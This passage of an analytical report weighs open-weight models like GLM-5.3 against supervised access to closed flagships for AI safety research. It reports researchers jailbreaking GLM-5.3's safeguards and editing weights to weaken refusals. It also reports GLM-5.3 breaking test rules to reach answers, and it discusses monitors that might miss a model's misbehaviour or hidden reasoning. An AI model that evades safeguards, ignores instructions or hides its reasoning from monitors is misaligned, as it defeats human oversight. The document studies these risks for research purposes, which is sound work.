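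Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is stronger still. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous, but the underlying numbers are still informative. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks, whereas GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

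Independent researchers have found something similar. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases that let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. One attack cost about $1,000 in computation. This work looks a lot like OpenAI's other sign of High in cybersecurity, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI hasn't published a rating for GLM-5.3, but it would probably have trouble ruling out High.

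### How much of the range open models recover

GLM-5.3 is still well behind current flagships. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

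Estimates of the lag also differ. The Straits Times reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Counted back from late August, these lags put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of late January to late April 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so open models seem to have matched, at most, the first few months of progress above the threshold. They haven't matched any of the progress at Critical, which OpenAI's models reached in September.

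If the lag stayed between four and nine months, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and June 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that tighter American controls on computing power, along with other restrictions, could widen the lag to nine months. These dates are rough, because one large jump by a closed model could leave open models further behind. The possibility still matters for the objection, because researchers can wait out a lag, while OpenAI might never publish a model above its own release threshold.

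Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks, and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. OpenAI had treated its flagship models as High in biology since GPT-5, so a model a few months behind GPT-5.5 could well be at that level. But this is a third-hand report, and performance on such tasks is only indirect evidence that a model would help novices.

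Open models are probably all below High in AI self-improvement. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capabilities and to the newer Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's first released model at High in self-improvement, came out almost a year after GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also further behind overall than in hacking, and an earlier CAISI (2026) evaluation put its overall lag at about eight months. A researcher who picks an open model for its hacking skill may therefore get one that is less like a flagship in other ways, such as planning or recognising a test.

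### Whether these developers have a release threshold

The staged release of GLM-5.3 showed that Z.ai takes some care in publishing its models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a two-week delay to the weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

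Z.ai also defended the release on principle, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. If Z.ai has a release threshold for cybersecurity, it is above GLM-5.3's capabilities. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open suggests that Meta too may accept more capability in an open model than OpenAI does.

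The safeguards don't stop much research or misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, and that it still performed most normal tasks.

### What an unrelated model can stand in for

An open sibling shares some of the flagship's training methods but is less capable. An open model from another developer may reach part of the flagship's capability range, but its training data and methods differ. Researchers have to decide which difference matters less for their question.

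In the invented case of the monitor, the group could retrain GLM-5.3 instead of gpt-oss to misbehave. The monitor would then be tested against an attacker that can build real exploits, which answers much of the critic's complaint. But if GLM-5.3 writes out more of its reasoning than Astra and has less control over that reasoning, its misbehavior would be easier to catch than Astra's, and the group could still be too optimistic about the monitor.

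Findings about a model's propensities are the least likely to hold for other models. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so it reached correct answers by breaking the rules of the test. This shows that a model with strong cyber skills can also ignore instructions. It is weak evidence of how often Astra does so, because even two successive OpenAI flagships can differ greatly in such behaviour.

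The models may be partly related, however. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a similar claim in November. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the accusation, according to Tom's Hardware.

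If the accusation is true, a Chinese model might have picked up some habits of the American models whose answers it was trained on. That could make it a better proxy, but outsiders usually don't know which model supplied the answers or how many of them the developer used. A model can also learn to copy another's answers without reproducing the activations behind them. The House report warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

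### Supervised access to closed flagships

Testing the flagship directly removes the need for a proxy. AISI gets access to some models before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's test of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer couldn't have repeated this test because the safeguards on the public versions would have interfered.

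Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, and no study of gpt-oss could have shown how a model capable of it behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

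AISI calls these results a lower bound, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them. But the network was easier to attack than some real ones, because no human or AI team responded to the attack and one Windows protection for stored credentials was turned off, as it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Supervised access makes such a study possible, but someone would still have to recruit participants and run it.

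Other evaluators have had different kinds of access. SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had retrained for harm, METR saw transcripts from one, and Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought. UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with "system-level safeguards disabled" for their Kimi K3 comparison. Disabling such safeguards doesn't necessarily remove refusals trained into the model, and it isn't the same as retraining the model for harm.

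Access to a flagship's activations or weights appears to be much rarer. AISI says some safety research needs weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work, and lists this among the benefits of open models. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that even a government institute with early access can't do all such work on closed flagships.

Supervised access also goes to a small group, mainly government institutes and specialist evaluators, and a university group with a good idea generally doesn't get it. Developers can also restrict what evaluators publish, as METR's nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI shows. For whatever reason, UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 comparison reports only an average for the American models, without naming them, so a reader can't tell how far Kimi K3 was behind any particular flagship. AISI did name the models in its July comparison and its Zero Energy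 results.

### The risks of drawing conclusions from closed models

Measurements of a closed model may be unreliable even when it is the right model to study. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for research meant to predict how a model will behave. They give three reasons.

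The first is versioning, the problem that hosted models can change or disappear. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

The second problem is credit assignment. A closed product may include hidden instructions, filters, search tools and several models, so a researcher can't tell which part produced an answer. For example, if a chatbot refuses to write an exploit, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter.

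Closed products also restrict the information researchers can get. To test whether a model understands that someone without a pillow could fill a sweater with leaves but not with water, a researcher should compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and "water", since its top answer may be neither. Most closed products don't show these probabilities, and Michaelov and colleagues know of none that provides a model's internal states.

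They therefore recommend an open-weight model wherever one is adequate, with some exceptions. A closed model is acceptable for showing that a system is capable of something, because a single success can prove it. Closed models are also appropriate when they are the object of study, as in research on how deployed systems affect their users, provided that researchers address the threats to validity as far as they can.

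Much of the safety research at issue here falls under that exception, because it is about GPT-6.2 Astra rather than language models in general. Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy are an existence proof. They show that it could complete the range, which remains true however the product later changes. They also suggest a success rate above about 74%, but only for the version AISI tested and under the same conditions. A measured rate of deception may no longer hold at launch, because the developer might alter the model after the test.

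Supervised access can reduce these problems. Disabling the safeguards removes one source of confusion about what produced an answer, and a developer could agree to keep the tested version available. Other researchers still couldn't repeat the work unless the developer gave them access too, whereas anyone with enough computing power can check a result from GLM-5.3.

### Which research each route suits

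| Research question | Open sibling, such as gpt-oss | Unrelated open model, such as GLM-5.3 | Supervised access to the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the model help an attacker? | Too weak to show much | Useful for the lower part of High in cybersecurity, and perhaps in biology | Best, if evaluators run trials with people |
| Do safeguards hold when the model has dangerous abilities? | Shows which attacks get past refusals | Good for safeguards built into the weights | Best for filters and monitoring around a hosted product |
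| How often does the flagship deceive or exceed its authority? | Poor guide | Poor guide | Best, for the version tested |
| Can a detector that reads activations catch a skilled attacker? | Tests the method on a weak attacker | Best option for most outsiders | Best, if the developer allows access to activations |
| What does harmful retraining do to a highly capable model? | Shows the effect at a lower level | Best option for most outsiders | The developer would probably have to do the retraining |

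Researchers can also combine the three. If a detector works on both gpt-oss and GLM-5.3, which come from different companies and differ in skill, that is better evidence than either result alone, though neither result covers a model at Critical trained with OpenAI's latest methods. The researchers could then publish a prediction for Astra and ask an institute with access to check it. Even a few days of supervised testing would give them some evidence of whether their results carry over.

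### Proposals for tiered access

Wider access to flagships would make this sort of check easier. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which systems. They sort systems into three tiers:

- AI for Learning consists of deliberately limited models, which anyone could use and, where appropriate, download.
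- AI for Exploration serves research and development with models below the frontier. Users of the more capable ones might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use and no public weights.

Regulators would assess each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. They would assign it the highest tier indicated by any of these. A moderately capable system could therefore be placed in the top tier because it acts for long periods with little supervision.

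This would move decisions about access from developers to public bodies, which might make those decisions less dependent on commercial interests. The proposal also calls for structured access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in the two upper tiers. But Toh and Jain put safety and alignment research in the middle tier, which covers only models below the frontier thresholds. Unless safety researchers also qualified as auditors, or their organisations were vetted for the top tier, they could study only roughly the models that the objection says are too weak.

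The proposal also doesn't settle whether auditors could see a model's activations. Michaelov and colleagues describe an American research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets researchers read the internal states of open models running on shared computers. A developer or institute could offer a similar service for a flagship model without sharing the weights. The service would need strict limits on what users could extract, but it would let outsiders test a detector on the model it is meant to monitor.
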